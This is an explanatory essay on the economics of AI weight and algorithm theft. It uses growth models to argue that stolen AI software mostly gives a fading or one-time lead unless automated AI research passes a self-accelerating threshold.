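# Compute growth and whether stolen AI software gives more than a one-time gain

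## What does it mean to say that stolen AI software has only a level effect?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large file of numbers. A developer produces the file by running a learning procedure over large amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialized chips. Anyone who copies the file can run the same model on their own chips. A few American companies make the most capable models, known as frontier models, and theft by a rival state is a current concern. Security reviews placed two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, at or just below level three on a five-level scale of protection, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

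People disagree about how much the theft of AI software would matter over the years. The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, argues that trillions of dollars of American investment count for nothing if China can copy the finished model or the key technical secrets behind it. On another view, drawn from the economics of growth, a theft moves the thief forward once, perhaps a long way, but does not change how fast it progresses afterward. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which raises the rate of progress.

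### Weights, compute and algorithmic efficiency

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Suppose a program predicts the price of a house with the formula *price = a × floor area + b*. It has two weights, *a* and *b*. Training means adjusting them until the predictions fit a list of past sales. After that, anyone who has the formula and the two numbers can predict the price of a house without seeing the list. A frontier model works on the same principle, but has so many weights that they fill terabytes of storage. The formula that uses the weights is the model's architecture.

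Compute is the processing work that chips do, and AI developers use it in three ways. Training compute (T) goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Experimental compute (E) goes into the research before that run, such as a hundred small trial runs to find out which of two training recipes works better. Inference compute (K) goes into running a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the lab's own engineers.

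*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between research and development and inference. Chips count as usable compute for any of these purposes only if they are installed, powered, networked and supplied with enough memory and software to train or run frontier models.

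Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency (A) as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A doubles when a new method reaches the same test scores with half the compute. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Matching its skill at predicting text took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. For today's models, including the later stages of training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of that gain may come from better data, so the term "algorithmic" is imprecise.

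Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute, A × T. A lab that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. This calculation assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every size of training run, but some methods help more in larger runs. In an experiment that Epoch AI recounts, the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. Such a method is a scale-dependent algorithm, and a thief whose training runs are smaller than the victim's gains less from it.

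### Level effects and growth effects

The standard illustration of a level effect comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In the model, a country consumes part of its income each year and invests the rest in capital such as machines, buildings and roads. More capital per worker raises output per worker, but with diminishing returns, so the tenth machine in a workshop adds less than the first. Upkeep grows in proportion to capital, so ten machines need ten times the upkeep of one.

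Now suppose the country permanently raises its savings rate from 20 to 30 percent of income. Investment jumps, and for some years the economy grows faster. But each new machine adds less output than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to their number. Eventually the extra saving is only enough to maintain the larger stock of machines. From then on, output per worker grows as fast as technology improves, say 2 percent a year, as it did before. In the model, long-run output per worker is proportional to s^(α/(1−α)), where s is the savings rate and α is capital's share of income. With the textbook value of one third for α, the exponent is one half, so the country ends up √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as rich as it would have been, and the gain stays at 22 percent.

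By contrast, a country gets a growth effect if its savings rate stays the same but its technology starts to improve by 3 percent a year instead of 2. After ten years, the country is only 10 percent above its old path. It passes the 22 percent mark in year 21, and after a century it is 2.65 times as rich as it would have been.

A logarithmic chart shows the difference. Each step up its vertical axis multiplies by the same factor, so anything that grows at a constant rate appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. With the higher savings rate, the country's line bends upward and then runs parallel to the old one. With faster technical progress, the line becomes steeper. On an ordinary chart, the gap from the old path widens in both cases, since even a constant 22 percent of a growing income is a growing sum, so the two cases are easy to confuse.

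If a thief's effective compute grows tenfold a year and stolen methods triple it overnight, its new growth line on a logarithmic scale runs parallel to the old one, at three times the value. The thief is then just under six months ahead of its former schedule (log 3 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.48 years), and if the effect is purely one of level, it never gets further ahead. Its lead may even shrink if it would have discovered the same methods itself a little later.

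A level effect can be large. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that stolen methods could compress years of AI progress for an adversary. Gaining those years once would still be a level effect. A burst of progress just after a theft would not show whether the theft had a level effect or a growth effect, because Solow's country also grew faster for a while before it returned to its old rate.

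### The argument in premises

The claim that theft has only a level effect rests on three premises.

1. The growth rate of an actor's usable compute sets the long-run pace of its AI progress.
2. A theft delivers software and no chips.
3. The stolen software does not change how fast chips reach the thief and go into service.

It follows that a theft shifts the thief's starting point and leaves its long-run growth rate where it was.

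The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give it a formal basis in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by task length, the hours a person would need for the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. They derive that the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. Their model includes algorithmic progress, but it treats experimental compute as the only input to finding better algorithms. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out runaway progress through software alone. The premise therefore fails if AI researchers can keep improving algorithms at an undiminished pace on a fixed stock of chips. If the improvement kept accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

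Premise 2 is close to a definition, but it is false if the same break-in also gives the thief use of the victim's computers. Smuggled chips don't make it false, because they count toward the thief's compute growth with or without a stolen model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, reports that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled AI chips.

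Premise 3 is false if the stolen model causes a lasting increase in the growth rate of the thief's chip factories, power supply or data centers. A model that doubled chip output once would have only another level effect. The stolen model could also speed up compute growth through income, since in the model of Cunningham and colleagues more capable AI raises income, which buys more compute.

One common objection appears to be about the conclusion but is really about premise 1. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on the motives for theft, Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that multiplies its owner's AI research effort by five. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research fivefold and leapfrog its rivals. But if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, a fivefold jump in research effort works much like the jump in the savings rate. Progress surges, then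 returns to its old rate of growth from a higher level. The surge would last only if each better model raised research effort again by enough to outpace the growing difficulty.

### What a thief can take

"Stolen AI" can mean several different things. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) lists models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware as separate kinds of property that Chinese companies might acquire. For the level-effect argument, the main distinction is between weights and training methods.

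A thief who takes only the weights gets a finished product. RAND (2024) lists only two other requirements for using it: inference compute and the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The number of copies the thief can run depends on its chips. The thief also gets the result of a training run it could perhaps never have afforded, but it cannot reuse the compute from that run to train a successor. The theft leaves the thief's own A and T unchanged unless it uses the stolen model for research or trains its own models on the stolen model's outputs (distillation).

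A thief who takes only methods, such as the training recipe, has no model to run until it uses its own compute to train one, and a scale-dependent recipe may work less well at the thief's scale. But the theft raises the thief's A, and the gain carries over to every model it trains from then on. The thief also needs to run fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. A thief with both weights and methods can use the victim's current model at once and start on the next one with the victim's level of knowledge.

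Stealing a model's weights mostly doesn't give away the methods used to develop it. Similarly, someone who stole the house-price formula couldn't tell from its two numbers how the statistician chose the sales data or which other formulas failed. Banerjee judges that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", except when a model has learned its developer's internal documents, since a thief could ask the model about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

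Researchers have also recovered some information about training data from weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after a final round of training and used the difference to search a public collection for documents similar to the training data. On a task of sorting news articles, a model trained on their selection scored 80 percent, against 65 percent with randomly chosen documents and 88 percent for the expert benchmark. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the proportions in which a developer had mixed different kinds of data, with an average error of about 5 percentage points for one small model and 10 for another. Both methods need the original weights as well as the retrained ones, and a thief may hold only the final set. They also only approximate the data, which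 is one ingredient of the recipe, so weights reveal only a little about training.

Written methods can also be incomplete. Lohn compares stealing them to stealing the designs for the machines that print the most advanced chips. The thief would still be far from having a working machine, because keeping one running takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. But Lohn adds that companies are now writing down this kind of experience so that AI agents can use it, and a thief can copy what they write.

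### Ahead of what?

A level effect is the difference between where the thief stands after the theft and where it would have stood at the same date without the theft. Public debate more often compares the thief with the leader, and that comparison can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the leader's effective compute quadruples every year and the thief's triples. Gaps of this size exist even between American rivals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a theft triples the thief's effective compute, the thief will have three times as much as it would have had without the theft, in that year and every later year. This level effect lasts, but the thief still loses a quarter of its position relative to the leader each year, so in a little under four years it is as far behind as it was just before the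 theft.

The opposite confusion is also possible, because a thief can catch up with the leader without gaining a growth effect. It may draw level on the day of the theft, or it may close the gap later because the leader has paused its training runs or run short of power, which has nothing to do with what the thief stole. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen models could bring China "long-term technological parity" with the United States. If the three premises hold, one theft could produce lasting parity only if the thief's compute then grew as fast as the leader's. A thief that stole every new model would not need such growth. It would advance at the leader's pace, a fixed delay behind, for as long as its access lasted.

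## Why might compute growth set the long-run pace of AI progress?

The pace of AI progress may depend on the supply of chips, even though much of that progress comes from better methods. Developers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments use chips. If each improvement takes more experiments than the one before, a lab needs ever more compute to keep improving its methods at a steady rate.

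### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones put this idea into an equation in 1995. Earlier growth models implied that more researchers would make an economy grow faster for good. Yet rich countries had been multiplying their research workforces for decades without any lasting rise in growth. Jones explained the mismatch by assuming that ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues apply his equation to AI:

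dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the amount that research adds to algorithmic efficiency, A, per year. On the right, E is experimental compute, and λ measures the returns to research effort. Doubling experimental compute doubles the gain if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for instance because some experiments overlap. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant that depends on the units.

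Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = c · E^λ / A^β

A growth rate here means the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart, so a quantity that quadruples every year grows twice as fast as one that doubles. The top of the fraction grows at the rate λ·g_E and the bottom at the rate β·g_A. Suppose the top grows faster. Then the fraction rises, and since the fraction is g_A, the bottom speeds up until it keeps pace. If the bottom grows faster, g_A falls until the two match. They match when β·g_A = λ·g_E, so in the long run

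g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

This result depends only on the growth rate of experimental compute, not on the levels of E and A, so a one-time addition to either, stolen or not, leaves the long-run rate unchanged.

The arithmetic is easiest when λ = β = 1. The equation becomes dA/dt = c·E, so each unit of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount to efficiency. Suppose a lab starts with an efficiency of 1 and gains one unit of efficiency per unit of experimental compute. Its compute doubles every year until year 4 and then stops growing.

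| Year | Experimental compute | Efficiency at start | Efficiency at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ×2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | ×2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | ×2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | ×2 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | ×1.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 32 | ×1.33 |
| 7 | 8 | 32 | 40 | ×1.25 |

From year 5 on, the lab still finds as much each year as it did in year 4, but that amount is a shrinking share of what it already has. If the lab's compute had instead kept growing, but at half the old rate, doubling every two years, the yearly gain would have fallen toward a factor of 1.41, which is also a doubling every two years.

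g_A approaches its long-run value quickly when compute grows quickly. If λ is 1 and experimental compute quadruples every year, the gap halves about every six months. Whitfill and colleagues also put this half-life in months, so they treat the long-run formula as a fair description of the present.

All this depends on β being greater than zero. If β were zero, a fixed stock of chips would improve algorithms at a constant rate forever, and if it were negative, progress on a fixed stock would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research. Past studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same, as long as AI does not add to the research effort. The ratio λ/β can also be measured, since on a steady path it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the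 growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and research effort to have each grown about threefold a year, which makes the ratio about 1, though they call their calibration very rough.

### From efficiency to task length

Effective compute is A × T, so its growth rate is g_A + g_T. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β)·g. In the example, both kinds of compute double every year at first, so effective compute quadruples every year. If they doubled only every two years, effective compute would double every year in the long run, half the original growth rate.

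Whitfill and colleagues link effective compute to capability by starting from two steady trends. The length of the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research and development compute also grew roughly exponentially between 2018 and 2025. The researchers reconstructed the compute figures from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars into computing operations.

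They assume that task length depends only on effective compute, which grows steadily in their model when compute does. If task length also grew steadily, then each 1 percent increase in effective compute must have raised task length by the same percentage throughout, which makes the relationship a power law. They estimate this percentage at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the power law continues to hold, the growth rate of task length will be proportional to that of compute.

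The power law implies that, for models built with the same methods, a plot of task length against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for different families of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family comes in several sizes that share their training methods. They measured the Llama models directly on the software tasks, though less carefully than usual, and inferred the Qwen models' task lengths from other tests.

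A single slope explained most of the variation across the 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the larger models had less text per weight. When the researchers replaced each model's actual training compute with the minimum needed to predict text equally accurately, the R² rose to 0.949.

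This result supports only half of the argument. The test varies training compute with methods held fixed, so it is evidence about how effective compute turns into capability. It cannot show whether experimental compute sets the pace at which methods improve. That half of the argument comes from the Jones equation.

### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Total growth over that period is about 10,000-fold.

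The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that annual growth had fallen to 2.6-fold by November 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's growth will also settle at about 2.5-fold a year. Chips deliver 49 percent more computing power per dollar each year, so the rest of the growth in sales, a factor of about 1.7, comes from higher spending. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant and thinks it could be a lull between chip generations.

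Training compute has been able to grow faster than the stock of chips because labs have trained for longer and used a larger share of the world's chips, but both trends have limits. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, accounting for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier runs should reach that length around 2027.

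Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share were 20 percent and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep compute quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

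Experimental compute matters in the Jones equation, and most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments and related work. Final training runs took about a tenth of research compute spending at OpenAI. Denain and Wu put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computing than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often between experiments than during a long final run.

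The proportional rule assumes that training and experimental compute grow together, but in 2025 they did not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Whitfill and colleagues show that the rule would still hold despite such a divergence if the ratio of experimental to training compute equaled λ/β. They find that plausible, but it seems inconsistent with their own figures, which put training at a tenth of research compute, a ratio of nine to one, and λ/β at about 0.95. The rule therefore holds only if the two kinds of compute grow together over the long run, though they may diverge in a given year.

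### What a slowdown would do

Forecasters often multiply the growth rates of compute and algorithms as if they were independent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. If investment stopped growing, the same method would still give 4.5-fold growth a year (1.5 × 3).

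The Jones equation gives a lower figure. If efficiency triples each year while compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, then λ/β is about 0.83. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the yearly gain in efficiency would eventually fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.4, and effective compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year. Slower compute growth therefore reduces the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing the search for better methods.

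Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay for OpenAI. They used the company's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterward. An AI system that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

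The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress toward it has to happen during the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which each increase in compute can help a little less than the last. This curve matched the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than the straight line and gave longer delays, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

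Suppose growth in the compute that frontier labs use for research slowed from fivefold a year, the pace of training compute since 2020, to 2.5-fold, the pace of chip sales. Under the rule, task length would then double about every 12 months instead of every seven.

### What two steady trends cannot show

Steady growth in both compute and task length does not show that one caused the other, because staff, spending and revenue at AI companies also grew fast over much of the same period. If people rather than chips limited the search for better methods, tripling the number of researchers every year could also triple efficiency every year, and the charts of compute and task length would look just as straight. A slowdown in compute would then slow progress less. With training compute growing fivefold a year, halving that growth rate would cut the growth of effective compute by about 30 percent,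 instead of the 50 percent expected if efficiency gains also depended on compute.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues consider a case between these two, where researchers and experimental compute both contribute. They give researchers about two thirds of the weight and assume that the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by about 45 percent, only slightly less than the original 50 percent. They add that staff growth might slow along with compute growth, since the same investment pays for both, which would bring the cut back to 50 percent.

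The small difference depends partly on slow staff growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Using the threefold rate in the same formula brings the loss below 40 percent.

A period in which compute growth and AI progress changed by different amounts would be better evidence of whether compute sets the pace than two trends rising in parallel. Such a period may have begun in late 2025. Globaia reports an October 2026 estimate by METR, the research organization that measures task length, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before then, and that faster growth in training compute is not the reason.

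AI researchers are a bigger problem for the model than human ones because their number and skill depend partly on algorithmic efficiency, while the number of human researchers is set outside the model. Better methods make AI researchers more capable, which helps them find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this loop, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so using their result as evidence against one would be circular. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, later added the loop to the same equation.

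Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research "contestable." They made it because they find it plausible and it keeps the mathematics simple. They write that their model is accurate "only if the compute bottleneck approximation is good," or until a software intelligence explosion begins. They also say they cannot guarantee that the relationship will hold after 2025, and they do not consider a test on two model families decisive.

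Even with unlimited research labor, compute could hold back progress if better methods helped only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of the lab's methods (A). If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the lab gets more training compute.

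But they also suggest a reason methods to date have favored large runs. Labs expected their compute to keep growing, so they had little cause to look for methods that suit small runs. A lab stuck with a fixed stock of chips might look for such methods instead, as academic groups do to some extent now.

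## If compute sets the pace, what does a theft change?

If compute growth sets the long-run pace of AI progress, the effect of a theft depends on which part of the Jones equation it changes. Stolen methods raise the thief's efficiency, A, once. A stolen model that works as a research assistant multiplies research effort. If the thief also uses that model to build better AI researchers, efficiency and research effort start to raise each other. Whitfill and colleagues do not discuss theft, but solving their equation for each of these changes shows how long the gain would last. The examples use round parameter values for illustration, not estimates.

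### A one-time jump in efficiency

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and the thief's compute triples every year. Since λ/β is 1, its efficiency also triples every year. Then it steals methods that make its training ten times as efficient. In the model, this tenfold advantage over its old path fades, whereas Solow's country stayed 22 percent richer after it raised its savings rate.

The reason is easiest to see in the quantity A^β, which here is the square root of A. The Jones equation implies that

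d(A^β)/dt = β · c · E^λ

The right side of the equation contains experimental compute but not A, so the amount each year's research adds to A^β depends on the thief's chips and not on how good its methods already are. In effect, A^β is a running total of the research behind the thief's methods.

If that total is 1 just before the theft, a tenfold jump in A raises it to √10, or 3.16, so the stolen methods are equivalent to 2.16 times all the research the thief had done until then. This addition stays fixed, while the thief's own total grows by a factor of √3 a year and reaches 9 after four years. The combined total is then 11.16 instead of 9. Squaring that ratio gives 1.54, so the thief's methods are only about one and a half times as efficient as they would have been without the theft.

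For a jump by any factor m, the ratio of the new path to the old one after t years is

[1 + (m^β − 1) · e^(−λ·g_E·t)]^(1/β)

The exponential term shrinks toward zero, so the ratio falls toward 1. The term shrinks more slowly when compute grows more slowly. The table compares the thief whose compute triples every year with one whose compute grows 1.5-fold a year. The head start is the time the thief would have needed to reach the same effective compute without the theft.

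| Years since theft | Efficiency gain, compute tripling | Head start | Efficiency gain, compute growing 1.5-fold | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×10 | 13 months | ×10 | 34 months |
| 1 | ×5.1 | 9 months | ×7.6 | 30 months |
| 2 | ×3.0 | 6 months | ×6.0 | 26 months |
| 4 | ×1.5 | 2 months | ×3.8 | 20 months |
| 8 | ×1.05 | under 1 month | ×2.0 | 11 months |

A thief that is short of new chips therefore benefits from stolen methods the longest, because its own research takes longer to far exceed what it stole. It still progresses more slowly than a thief with plenty of chips.

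The thief keeps what it learned, and its advantage fades only in proportional terms. If its efficiency was 1 before the theft, it reaches about 125 after four years instead of 81, so the absolute difference grows from 9 to 44. The proportional advantage shrinks because the thief would have found many of the same improvements itself, and because further improvements are harder to find once its methods are already good. In Solow's model, the benefit of a one-time gift of machines fades for a similar reason. An unchanged savings rate doesn't cover the upkeep of the extra machines, so the country's income drifts back to its old path.

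If ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), the thief would stay ten times ahead. With β above zero, the lead fades at a speed that depends on λ, but the growth rates of compute and efficiency determine only the ratio λ/β. If both parameters were 1, the tenfold gain would fall to 1.1 after four years. If both were 0.25, it would fall to 2.5. In either case, stolen methods alone do not produce even a permanent level effect.

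### A lasting multiple of research effort

A stolen model could instead permanently multiply the thief's research effort, by five in Banerjee's example. With λ and β again at 0.5 and compute tripling, after one year the thief's efficiency would be 2.3 times what it would have been without the theft. The ratio would be 3.3 after two years and 4.4 after four, and it would approach five. Efficiency would then triple every year, as before, and the thief would stay about nine months ahead of its old schedule. The gain is permanent only if the thief would never have had such a model without the theft. Otherwise it starts to fade on the day the thief would have built one.

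### AI researchers who improve with better methods

A fixed multiplier leaves out the possibility that AI researchers themselves get better. Suppose AI researchers make up a share α of research effort. Their number grows with the compute available to run them, and their quality rises with algorithmic efficiency. Let η measure the strength of that link, so that η = 1 means that doubling A doubles the output of a given stock of AI researchers. If all the compute that goes into research grows at the rate g, research effort grows at g + αη·g_A. On a steady path, efficiency grows at λ/β times that rate, and solving for g_A gives

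g_A = (λ/β) · g / (1 − αη·λ/β)

Suppose λ/β = 1, α = 0.5 and compute triples every year. If human staff growing 1.5-fold a year supply the half of research effort that does not come from experimental compute, efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year. If AI researchers of fixed quality replace the staff, that half also triples every year, and so does efficiency. If the AI researchers also improve with efficiency (η = 1), each gain in efficiency raises research effort, which raises efficiency again by half as much, then a quarter as much, and so on. Together these gains double the growth rate, so efficiency triples every six months, or grows ninefold a year.

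Compute growth still sets the pace when AI does the research. If it stopped, efficiency growth would eventually stop too, whereas a growing human staff would have kept efficiency rising by 1.22-fold a year. An extra percentage point of compute growth adds two points to efficiency growth with improving AI researchers, compared with half a point with human staff. Automating research therefore makes progress both faster and more dependent on chips.

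Stolen weights alone don't let the thief benefit from the feedback between AI researchers and the methods they improve, because a stolen model that never changes is an AI researcher of fixed quality. The thief also has to turn each improvement in methods into better AI researchers, mostly by training successors on its own chips.

Growth also takes years to reach its new rate. If, on the first day, the AI researchers were worth exactly as much as the staff they replaced, and λ and β were again 0.5, then after one year efficiency would be growing 2.8-fold per year, after two years 3.8-fold, and after four years 6.1-fold.

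There are no public data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI researchers, so α is a guess. Cunningham and colleagues offer an indirect check. They estimate that the feedback would sustain an acceleration by itself if each one-point gain on a broad index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by 15 percent. From staff surveys at Anthropic, they calculate an increase of about 9 percent, which they consider an overestimate. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6 as a rough ceiling for the product αη·λ/β in recent years, so the 0.5 in the example is not extreme. They expect the figure to be rising.

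The share α may not stay constant either. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. A shift like that gives a burst of research labor that ends when there is no more compute to reassign. If experiments then become the scarce input, extra AI researchers add less and α falls.

### Would the thief have automated research anyway?

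A rise from 2.1-fold to ninefold growth would be a growth effect if theft were the thief's only way to get automated AI researchers. But several companies are already developing their own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. A capable rival could expect to develop automated researchers later without stealing anything.

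Suppose the thief would have automated its research on its own two years later. In the example, its efficiency at the end of those two years is 1.8 times what it would have been without the theft. If the stolen AI researchers had been worth ten times the human staff from the first day, the factor would be 5.4. After the two years, efficiency follows the same equation with or without the theft and approaches the same long-run growth rate, so the only remaining effect is a difference in level.

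Even that difference fades, for the same reason the one-time jump in efficiency does. Without the theft, the thief automates with less advanced methods, so it has easier improvements left to find and grows slightly faster for a while than it would with the theft. After another four years, the advantage of 1.8 has fallen to 1.1. Automating earlier therefore gives a temporary lead, and its size depends mainly on how many years the theft saved.

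### Where the formula breaks down

All this holds only while αη·λ/β stays below 1. As the product approaches 1, the formula gives enormous growth rates. Above 1 it gives a meaningless negative number, because efficiency keeps accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips and never settles into a steady growth rate.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyzes the case where AI does all the research and AI labor equals compute times A. The Jones equation then contains A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, this power is above 1 and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord takes this as a sign that some limit missing from the model must apply before then.

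Chan and colleagues report estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research effort, the counterpart of λ/β, in three subfields of AI. With research fully automated and η at 1, every value in that range is past the breaking point. With α at 0.5, even 1.9 falls just short of it, but under the formula efficiency would then grow 38 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. Reaching that rate would take years, so the long-run figure is a poor guide to the near future.

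Past the breaking point, a one-time gain in efficiency from theft no longer fades. The thief's progress relative to its old path keeps growing, because an actor with better methods accelerates sooner. The claim that theft has only a level effect therefore holds only if the thief has not passed that point.

### The thief and the leader

So far we have compared the thief with the path it was on before the theft. Its gap to the leader depends on how fast both actors' compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which works out to the same yearly rate. Suppose the leader's compute grows at this rate and the thief's grows at an assumed 2.2-fold a year.

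The leader's compute advantage then widens by a factor of 3.3/2.2 = 1.5 each year. If λ/β is 1, its efficiency advantage eventually widens by the same factor, because more compute also allows more research. The gap in effective compute, which is the product of the two, then widens by a factor of 2.25 each year.

National totals give a rough starting point. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That makes the leader's compute 7.2 times the thief's. If λ and β are 0.5 and each side has been on its own steady path, the leader's methods are also about 3.1 times as efficient. Suppose the thief steals all of the leader's methods at once. The table shows the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the thief's.

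| Years since theft | Without the theft | With the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 51 | 22 |
| 2 | 114 | 63 |
| 4 | 579 | 431 |

The theft closes the gap in methods completely, but the gap in chips remains and starts to reopen the gap in methods. After just over a year, the leader is as far ahead as it was before the theft.

*DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* reaches a similar view without a formal model. The essay predicts that China will probably steal the key early AI models, including ones that can fully replace human experts, because American companies will not secure them in time. After that, it argues, the main differences between the two countries will be compute, how long they take to adapt to a stolen model, and how well they use it. It ranks compute first, partly because the AI systems themselves can speed up adaptation and use.

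Measured in time, the thief falls about four months further behind each year. If its compute grows 2.2-fold a year and the leader's grows 3.3-fold, the thief takes a year to make the progress the leader makes in about eight months (ln 2.2 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.66). The result is sensitive to the leader's growth rate. If the leader's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, the latest global rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the thief's still grew 2.2-fold, the thief would fall only two months further behind each year, and the gap in effective compute would widen 1.4-fold a year.

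If both sides automated their research as in the example, the gap in effective compute would widen about 3.4-fold (1.5³) a year in the long run. The thief would still fall four months further behind each year, but more progress would happen in each month. Ord likewise warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

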